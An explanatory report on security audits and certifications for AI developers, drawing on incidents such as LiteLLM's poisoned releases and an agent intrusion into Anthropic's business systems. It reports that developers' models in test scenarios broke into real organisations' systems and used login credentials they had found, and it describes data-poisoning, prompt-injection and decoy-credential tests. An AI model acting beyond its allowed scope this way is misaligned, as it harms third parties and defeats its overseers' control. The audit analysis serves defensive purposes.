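### LiteLLM's poisoned releases

A breach at a certified company does not show that the audit was wrong. The failed control may have been out of scope, may have worked throughout the assessed period and failed later, or may have had a fault that no reasonable test would have found.

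LiteLLM makes software that gives developers a single interface to more than 100 AI models. On March 24, 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of it on PyPI, the main public library of Python software. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the code searched for cloud credentials, database passwords and other secrets and sent them to an outside address. PyPI quarantined both versions after about 40 minutes.

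The exposure could still have been large. TechInformed reports nearly 3.5 million LiteLLM downloads on a single day a week later. At that rate, there would be about 97,000 downloads in 40 minutes, though many would be of older, clean versions.

Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) links the attack to the March 19 compromise of Trivy, another company's security scanner that LiteLLM ran in its release process. LiteLLM later named three of its own weaknesses that made the damage worse: it shared one build environment between tasks, kept long-lived release credentials there, and did not pin Trivy to a specific version. The attackers appear to have bypassed the official release process and uploaded their versions directly to PyPI.

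LiteLLM was advertising SOC 2 and ISO 27001 compliance when it was hit by malware, and it had used Delve to obtain both, according to TechCrunch's *Delve did the security compliance on LiteLLM, an AI project hit by malware* (2026). This does not establish that a better audit would have prevented the attack.

Whether LiteLLM's SOC 2 examination should have caught the weakness depends partly on the report's scope, which LiteLLM's account of the incident does not cover. Bastion's *LiteLLM PyPI Supply Chain Attack* relates such attacks to several SOC 2 criteria, including CC6.1 on access and CC8.1 on changes. However, the criteria apply only to the system in the company's description. LiteLLM also sells a hosted service, LiteLLM Cloud, which the attack did not affect. If the report described only that service, the credentials for publishing on PyPI could have been out of scope. If it also covered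 the public packages, those long-lived credentials were a weakness that a competent accountant had good reason to question under CC6.1. In either case, a test of change approvals could have passed, because the attackers did not go through the approval process.

LiteLLM has since rebuilt its release process with isolated environments. It also announced that it would seek both certifications again, using the platform Vanta and independent auditors.

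### The intrusion into Anthropic's business systems

Anthropic runs a programme that pays outsiders for finding flaws. In October 2026 the security start-up Cathedral reported to Anthropic that Cathedral's AI agents had broken into Anthropic's internal systems. Cathedral's researchers had spent several days attacking Anthropic's own software without success. They then turned to the business software that Anthropic buys from other companies, and the agents found a way in within 12 hours.

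The two companies agree that the intrusion happened but differ on how serious it was. According to Big Bang News' *Hackeo a Anthropic* (2026), a Spanish-language report, Cathedral listed meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and internal Slack messages, some of them about advanced models. Anthropic did not confirm those categories but acknowledged access to a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems, which held business contact details and basic account records for some customers and partners. It said the researchers did not reach source code, model weights or users' conversations with Claude.

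TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours* recounts that Anthropic also told The Washington Post its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day. Inc. Russia's Russian-language summary of the Post's article adds that Anthropic accused Cathedral of exaggerating the danger to national security and of breaking the programme's rules by not disclosing everything it had done. Cathedral wrote in its report that it had kept its access to data to a minimum, in line with industry practice. Anthropic switched off the affected services until their suppliers confirmed they had closed the gaps, and there was no sign that anyone else had used the gaps.

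Anthropic says its SOC 2 reports and ISO 27001 certificate apply to commercial products such as Claude for Work and the API. A sales database or a personnel system is not part of those products, so the software that failed was probably outside the system the accountant examined. It is less clear whether supplier management was also outside the scope. SOC 2 criterion CC9.2 requires a company to manage the risks from its vendors, but an accountant applies it to vendors that matter to the service in scope. Alex Stamos, security chief of the AI company Cognition, read Cathedral's findings and saw a gap in how Anthropic handled outside software. An ISO 27001 auditor might have found the same gap if the management system covered those suppliers.

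The insurer's prompts may be safe on Brindle's model servers while its contacts, contract terms and support requests sit in a sales system that no assessor has examined. The insurer should ask which of Brindle's business systems hold information about its customers, and whether the SOC 2 report covers them.

Tom's Hardware reported that unauthorised access to Claude Mythos, a restricted Anthropic model, was partly due to suppliers' tools. If a developer's report carved out such a supplier, a customer would have to look for the failed control in the supplier's own report.

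### Incidents in test environments

The July 2026 failures were different because the developers' own models carried out the attacks. The week after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had found similar cases. Its models had been told to retrieve a secret from another machine in a fictional scenario, but they got into real organisations' systems. Two of the three affected organisations told Anthropic they had not previously detected the activity.

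OpenAI's list of products covered by SOC 2 and ISO 27001 includes no test environment, so as far as the public record shows, those assessments did not cover the test-environment isolation that failed. The same is probably true of Anthropic, given how it describes its certifications. The published scopes therefore give no reason to think the auditors missed these failures.

Big Bang News also mentions a break-in at OpenAI that month, citing The Washington Post. Researchers from Hacktron AI got into internal systems through flaws in OpenAI's developer community and later received a reward. The developer community is not on OpenAI's list of covered products either, but readers can't tell from this account which internal systems the researchers reached, so they can't tell whether an assessed control failed.

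### Comparing breach rates

Single incidents cannot show whether certification makes breaches less likely. Comparing the breach rates of certified and uncertified companies can also be badly misleading, because companies choose whether to seek certification.

Suppose that certification has no effect on breaches. Of 1,000 companies, 500 have strong security teams and a 5% chance of a breach each year, and the other 500 have weak teams and a 15% chance. Companies with strong teams find audits easier, so 80% of them get certified, compared with 20% of companies with weak teams.

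| | Strong teams | Weak teams | Expected breaches | Breach rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified | 400 | 100 | 35 | 7% |
| Not certified | 100 | 400 | 65 | 13% |

The certified companies have little more than half the breach rate of the others, although the certificate did nothing to lower it. A buyer may still find the difference useful, since the certificate helps to identify companies with strong teams. The difference would be a poor guide for a regulator considering compulsory certification, because a compulsory audit would not strengthen weak teams unless it improved their work.

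The bias can also make certificates look less effective than they are. Companies that sell to banks and governments are more likely to need a certificate and to attract serious attackers. Certified companies may also monitor their systems better, and so discover and report breaches that others never notice. Two of the organisations that Anthropic's models entered would have been counted in such a comparison as having had no breach.

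A better study would follow the same companies before and after certification and compare them with similar companies that sought it later. It would also have to record which systems each certificate covered, because an audit of Brindle's API is unlikely to prevent a theft from its training cluster.

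## Filling the gaps with AI-specific standards, added tests and legal duties

An accountant who has examined only the API of Brindle, the fictional developer, can tell customers nothing about its training cluster and little about how its agents behave when someone tries to mislead them. Brindle can get some of this missing evidence by adopting an AI-specific standard or paying its accountant to do more tests. If it grows large enough, Illinois law will require an outside audit.

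The table lists the main voluntary additions at the end of 2026.

| Addition | What it requires | Who checks it | Gap it helps to close |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 42001 | A management system for AI, including assessments of how AI affects people | An accredited certification body | Harm to people outside the company |
| AI Controls Matrix | Controls written for AI, with audit steps for each | Whichever auditor the developer asks to use it | Attacks that the general frameworks don't name |
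| NIST's AI overlays | Controls from SP 800-53, adapted to AI | Nobody yet, because NIST has not finished them | Missing guidance on models in the catalogue behind FedRAMP |
| NIST's AI cybersecurity profile | Outcomes to aim for, without fixed controls | Nobody: it is draft guidance | Lack of a shared way to plan AI security |
| AIUC-1 | Controls on an AI agent, and repeated attacks on it | The company behind the standard, with an accredited auditor | How agents behave |
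| Extra SOC 2 criteria | Whatever the developer adds, if an accountant can measure it | The accountant | Potentially any, including theft of weights |

### ISO 42001 and why it does not test weight security

ISO 42001 has the same structure as ISO 27001 but concerns how a company develops and uses AI. Aprio (2026), an accounting firm accredited to certify companies against it, says the standard covers the ethical, organisational and technical sides of AI throughout a system's life. Anthropic, which received its certificate in January 2025, listed four key elements: policies for ethical, secure and accountable development; testing and monitoring; transparency towards users; and clear responsibilities.

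The standard covers some harms that ISO 27001 misses, such as dangerous advice from a model. It requires a company to assess how its AI systems could affect individuals and society. One of its reference controls covers recording where training data came from, so an auditor can ask more directly about poisoned data.

ISO 42001 certification still doesn't test whether someone could steal the weights. Suppose Brindle seeks the certificate for its next model. The auditor asks who will approve the release, how Brindle assessed the model's effects on users, and what it did about bad test results. Brindle could answer well even if 80 researchers can read every checkpoint. ISO 42001 treats security as one of several aims for an AI system and leaves most of the detailed controls on access, encryption and monitoring to standards such as ISO 27001. It doesn't specify which attackers the company should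 be able to stop, and the auditor doesn't try to steal the weights.

A buyer who cares about the weights should therefore also ask for the ISO 27001 certificate and check that its scope includes the systems that hold the weights.

### The AI Controls Matrix

The Cloud Security Alliance's AI Controls Matrix, a catalogue of controls for AI, includes audit steps for model providers. Each control has a short specification, followed by steps for the auditor. The steps are much more specific to AI than anything in the general frameworks. For example, the specification for input validation requires a company to filter or block hostile input. The auditor then has to confirm that the provider regularly attacks its own model with manipulative prompts, including prompts in other languages and in media other than text, and uses the results to improve its controls.

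The matrix also calls for security tests against poisoning, misuse and extraction of the model. Retraining or a change in how customers use a model can trigger a new audit. If the provider fixes a model because of an audit, the auditor checks that the provider retested it.

The matrix's main weakness is that it sets no thresholds. Brindle could attack its model with 20 prompts a year or 20,000 and call either "regular". The Alliance tells auditors to use professional judgment, so two of them could grade the same programme differently. The matrix is probably most useful as a source of questions and criteria for an accountant or ISO auditor to use in an assessment the developer already undergoes.

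### NIST's unfinished guidance

An overlay adapts NIST's SP 800-53 catalogue of controls to one kind of system, as NIST has already done for supercomputers. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (2025) proposes five for AI, covering assistants based on language models, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and security controls for AI developers. The project's name referred to "Securing AI Systems" until October 2026, when NIST changed it because an executive order had told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence".

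The overlay for developers matters most to a company like Brindle. According to NIST (2025), it would connect the catalogue to SP 800-218A, which covers secure development, and to a draft on preventing the misuse of powerful models. But the project page lists only a concept paper from August 2025 and an annotated outline from January 2026. The outline covers predictive AI, such as a model that estimates whether a borrower will repay a loan. NIST (2026) plans to incorporate the outline into two later reports.

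An overlay would best suit FedRAMP's Rev5 path, but that path closes to new applicants in June 2027. A finished overlay could still help a 20x assessor decide how to apply an indicator on network traffic to a model server.

NIST's other project is a profile that applies the outcomes in its general Cybersecurity Framework to AI. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) came out as a preliminary draft in December 2025, and NIST took comments until January 30, 2026. NIST planned to follow it with an initial public draft during 2026. Brindle can use the preliminary draft to plan its work, but the draft is not a standard that Brindle can pass or fail.

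### AIUC-1 and the AICPA's offering for agents

AIUC-1 is a standard for AI agents that the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched in 2025. It comes closer than the other standards to requiring a fresh attack on the model. Sensiba (2026), one of the few firms accredited to assess agents under it, says that an independent auditor reviews the agent's code, configuration and logs, while AIUC attacks the agent with thousands of adversarial prompts. AIUC then issues the certificate. According to Schellman (2026), the first authorised auditor, AIUC retests the agent every quarter, which suits products that change several times a year.

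The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026) describes the AICPA's planned certification for AI systems as a combination of SOC 2 and AIUC-1. Combining them makes sense because an accountant can test the people and procedures around an agent while AIUC tests the agent itself. But the AICPA is still piloting the certification, so for now a buyer will usually have to ask for SOC 2 and AIUC-1 separately.

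One of the certified agents belongs to the accounting firm KPMG, which uses it to interview its staff by voice. KPMG (2026) reports that the agent underwent more than 900 technical tests on subjects such as prompt injection, false statements and content safety. That is substantial testing, but each subject received only some of the tests. If 100 of them were injection attempts and all 100 failed, KPMG could be 95% confident only that fewer than about 3% of similar attempts would succeed. CFO Dive quotes KPMG's Aisha Tahirkheli as calling the certification "evidence of rigor" and saying that it does not eliminate risks.

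AIUC also has an unusual number of roles. It launched the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the attacks, issues the certificates and sells insurance for agents. For ISO 27001, separate organisations write the standard, accredit the certifiers and carry out the audits. Selling insurance could make AIUC stricter when it certifies agents it also insures, since it loses money if they cause damage. It has less reason to be strict about agents it only certifies. A buyer should ask whether AIUC insures the agent, and for how much.

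The Cloud Security Alliance (2026) added AIUC-1 in June to its public STAR registry, where buyers can find certified agents. The certificate covers an agent as a product, so buyers can learn little from it about the cluster where the developer trained the underlying model.

### Adding criteria to a SOC 2 report

A SOC 2 report can cover criteria beyond the Trust Services Criteria, and accountants often call such a report "SOC 2+". Brindle would state the extra criteria in the report and describe the controls that meet them, and management's assertion would also cover them. The accountant would then test those controls and extend the opinion to the added criteria.

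The attestation standards require criteria to be relevant, objective, measurable, complete and available to readers. "Brindle adequately protects its model weights" would fail because two accountants, given the same evidence, could disagree about what "adequately" means. "No more than 20 people can copy the weights" would be measurable.

The system description must also cover everything the criteria apply to. If Brindle adds a criterion on weights but describes only the API, the accountant will test the copies of the weights on the serving machines and ignore the training cluster. Brindle should add the cluster and the weight store to the description. Its second hosting company would then probably count as a subservice organization, so customers would learn that this company holds Brindle's unreleased models.

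Agreed-upon procedures are a more modest option, in which the accountant carries out tests the company has specified and reports the results without giving an opinion. Sensiba's *AI Accuracy* promotes such reports for AI because SOC reports don't independently validate a model's accuracy. For the insurer that wants to send medical claims to Brindle, the accountant might submit 500 claim forms containing hidden instructions and report that the model followed the instructions in three of them. The insurer would then decide whether three was too many.

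AICPA's proposed revision of its criteria will not remove the need for such additions, because its AI topics would not be binding.

### Three sample criteria

The criteria below are examples, and a developer would need to adjust the numbers. "Covered model" means any model, finished or still in training, that cost more than $10 million to train.

| Subject | Criterion | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Weight access | At most 20 named people can copy a covered model's weights, counting every environment that holds them. The company stops any unauthorised transfer before 1% of the file has left. | List all very large files in storage and compare their permissions with the 20 names. Then try to send out a dummy file as large as the model, at three different speeds. |
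| Training-data integrity | The company can trace all of a covered model's training data to approved sources. Its screening removes at least 90% of planted test documents. | Pick 60 files from the training job's own log and trace each one back. Then add 250 marked, harmless documents to a copy of the incoming data, without telling the team that screens it. |
| Agent credentials | Each agent has its own identity. Its credentials expire within eight hours, work only on its assigned machine and permit only what a named person authorised. The company detects any use of a credential that it did not issue to that agent. | Pick 25 agent sessions from the servers' login records and find who authorised each. Copy a test agent's credential and try it on another machine, after it expires, and for a forbidden action. Leave a decoy password where the test agent will find it. |

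The number 20 in the first criterion comes from RAND's benchmark for SL3. The 1% limit leaves Brindle free to choose its controls but makes some choices impractical. If the model takes up a terabyte, 1% is 10 gigabytes, which an intruder can send in 80 seconds over a 1-gigabit-per-second connection. Few security teams could reliably react that fast. If Brindle caps outgoing traffic at 10 megabits per second, it has about 2.2 hours to react. The accountant should also test a very slow transfer, because a patient thief may hide one in ordinary traffic. At 100 kilobits per second, sending 1% takes more than nine days, so this part of the test has to start well before the period ends.

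The second criterion uses 250 documents because that many were enough to plant a trigger in a model in experiments by Souly and colleagues. Passing the test would make an attack harder without preventing it. If the screening removes 90% of poisoned documents, an attacker has to plant 2,500 to get 250 through, and someone who can publish 250 web pages can probably publish 2,500. The test documents should also change every year, or the screening team may learn to recognise those particular documents rather than poisoned documents in general. Most accountants would need a specialist to write the test documents.

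The third test includes a decoy password because of the July 2026 incident, in which OpenAI's models used login credentials they had found. If the test agent tried the decoy password at Brindle, the attempt would count as an exception only if nobody noticed it.

Brindle could adopt all three and still choose and pay the accountant who tests them, so the concerns about auditors' incentives remain. But specific tests make careless work easier to spot, because a customer can ask for the three transfer speeds and the time each alarm went off.

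### What the three state laws require

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on January 1, 2027. All three follow the same core template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Their main duties fall on large frontier developers, which are companies that train very large models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks. The engrossed bill published by the Illinois General Assembly defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. A model could do this by giving expert-level help with a chemical or biological weapon.

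The California law requires the developer to describe the cybersecurity practices that protect its unreleased model weights from unauthorised modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders. The Illinois framework must also cover cybersecurity, along with risks from the developer's internal use of its models, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. So if Brindle passed the revenue threshold, it would have to address the training cluster, which it can leave out of a SOC 2 report on its API.

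A general certificate does not satisfy these duties. The California law also requires Brindle to explain how its framework incorporates national and international standards, which it could do in part by citing an ISO 27001 certificate that covers the cluster. A certificate for the API alone would have little relevance to unreleased weights. The laws set no minimum level of protection. Brindle writes its own framework and then has to follow it, much as a SOC 2 audit checks the company against its own commitments.

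The reporting duties are also narrower than they appear. California gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and New York gives it 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Illinois also allows 72 hours. But under the California definition, a theft of weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. So Brindle would probably not have to report under that provision if someone copied its next model but had not yet used it.

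### The Illinois audit

Only Illinois requires an outside audit. Developers must have one every year, starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after they first qualify, whichever is later. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the auditor examines whether the developer meets the Act's obligations and assesses its internal controls for doing so. DLA Piper (2026) describes the audit more narrowly, as covering compliance with the section on frontier AI frameworks. Under that narrower reading, the auditor might not check, for example, how promptly the developer reported its incidents.

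The auditor reports whether the developer complied and makes recommendations. According to Carahsoft, a company that sells technology to governments, the auditor may have no financial interest in the developer, and the developer has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted version of the report. Carahsoft also lists penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

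Brindle's SOC 2 report could not replace this audit, because it has a different purpose and covers a different set of systems. Parts of it could be reused, though. If the accountant has already tested who can open the weight store, the Illinois auditor may not need to repeat that work. The law also requires the audit to follow generally accepted auditing standards, which accountants know well, and the auditor to have technical expertise in the safety of frontier AI. Few firms have both kinds of expertise, so mixed teams of accountants and AI specialists seem the most likely result.

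Cooley (2026) sees the law as a move from documenting how a company manages risk to demonstrating that its processes work. That is a real change, but a developer can still make the audit easier by promising less in its framework. The public will see only the redacted report, and a developer has good security reasons to redact the passages on how it protects its model weights.

### The EU's code of practice

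The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. A code of practice from July 2025 offers them a voluntary way to show compliance. Its safety and security chapter calls for signatories to set a security goal that identifies the attackers their protections should stop, including insiders and non-state outsiders. Signatories then have to choose measures that achieve the goal. An appendix lists some measures for protecting unreleased model weights, such as hardening the interfaces staff use to access them.

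None of the three general certifications requires this. If Brindle signed the code, it would have to decide whether technicians at its second hosting company count as insiders, a question its ISO 27001 auditor might never ask. The code is also stricter about theft than California is. It calls on signatories to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model, such as the removal of its weights, within five days, even if nobody has been hurt.

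An ISO 27001 certificate or SOC 2 report can support a provider's case that it complies, but neither creates a legal presumption of compliance, which the European Commission judges itself. The Next Web reported in August 2026 that the Commission can now evaluate models and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### RAND's four governance models

Brindle's extra criteria help customers only if their developer adopts them. To study how to improve security across the whole industry, Mitch and colleagues at RAND reviewed US compliance regimes in sectors such as nuclear power, chemicals, electricity and health care. They count seven regimes, although their overview lists eight, including FedRAMP and the payment card industry's data standard. They also reviewed the relevant literature and held 17 interviews between January and March 2025 with people from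 government, AI companies and the cybersecurity field, using RAND's security levels as a reference point.

The team concluded from these cases that a regime needs a capable body to lead it, clear requirements, and ways to verify and enforce compliance. It then sketched four models.

If the standards were mandatory, Congress would create a new institute in the Department of Commerce. The institute could inspect developers in person, arrange government penetration tests and suspend a developer's operations.

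The second model would extend FedRAMP. It would authorise the developer at one of three tiers, whereas FedRAMP today certifies a cloud service. Independent assessors would audit the developer periodically, and the government could revoke the authorisation.

With industry certification, a consortium would set the rules and list certified developers in a public registry. It could also decertify them.

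Self-regulation would leave security to each company. The government could still help by sharing intelligence, testing companies' defences and vetting their staff.

The team rated the four as follows. In the last column, "high" means a light burden.

| Model | Security achieved | Likelihood of compliance | Success in limiting the burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory government standards | High | High | Low |
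| FedRAMP-like authorisation of developers | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Industry certification | Medium-low | Medium-low | High |
| Self-regulation with government help | Low | Low | High |

The researchers assigned these ratings by judgment and did not measure how often companies in each regime suffered breaches. They also warn that the older regimes partly reflect political compromises, so their features are not necessarily worth copying. The compliance rating depends heavily on coverage, which favors mandatory schemes regardless of how well they work. Self-regulation never rates higher than industry certification, though the study says self-regulation imposes no burden.

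Mixtures of these models have appeared since 2025. The Illinois law is compulsory for large developers, like the first model, but it lets each developer write its own framework. RAND assumed strict common standards, including protection against nation-states, when it gave its "high" rating for security, so the Illinois law probably deserves a lower rating. AIUC-1 is an industry certification, but it covers agents rather than developers.

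In a recent example of self-regulation, technology companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on September 29, 2026, according to *Trump schimbă oficial denumirea AI în „Super Intelligence* (Moise, 2026), a Romanian report that draws partly on Reuters. The accord calls for strong internal controls, monitoring teams, checks by external auditors and board oversight. President Trump called it morally binding, but it has no legal force.

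### Reusing the general schemes or building a new one

Reusing the general schemes would be faster and cheaper. Most of the controls on Brindle's serving system are ordinary, and many assessors can already test them. Accreditation bodies and peer reviewers already supervise those assessors, however imperfectly, and buyers know how to request the reports. Brindle could include the three sample criteria in its next SOC 2 examination without waiting for a new institution.

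A large advantage of a new scheme is that someone other than the developer can set the scope. If a rule applies to every copy of a covered model's weights, Brindle can't satisfy it with a report on only its API. Common rules would also make developers easier to compare. Mitch and colleagues found that the security frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft draw on various standards, including SOC 2, SP 800-53 and RAND's levels, and that the companies plan to use different controls.

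But a new scheme can take years. NIST published its concept paper in August 2025, and sixteen months later it has not released a draft overlay for developers. Illinois's first audits are more than a year away. AIUC-1 shows that a private company can move faster, but doing so concentrates many roles in one company.

The general schemes should probably continue to cover the systems that serve customers, and new rules should cover only what those schemes leave to the developer's choice, especially the weights and the training cluster. The auditor applying the new rules should accept earlier test results for the same control on the same system. At Brindle, that would leave more time for trying to extract a dummy model from the cluster.

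Large customers can set requirements without waiting for a legislature to act. If a bank made the limit of 20 people and the 1% rule a condition of buying Brindle's API, Brindle's accountant would have a specific promise to test in the next examination.
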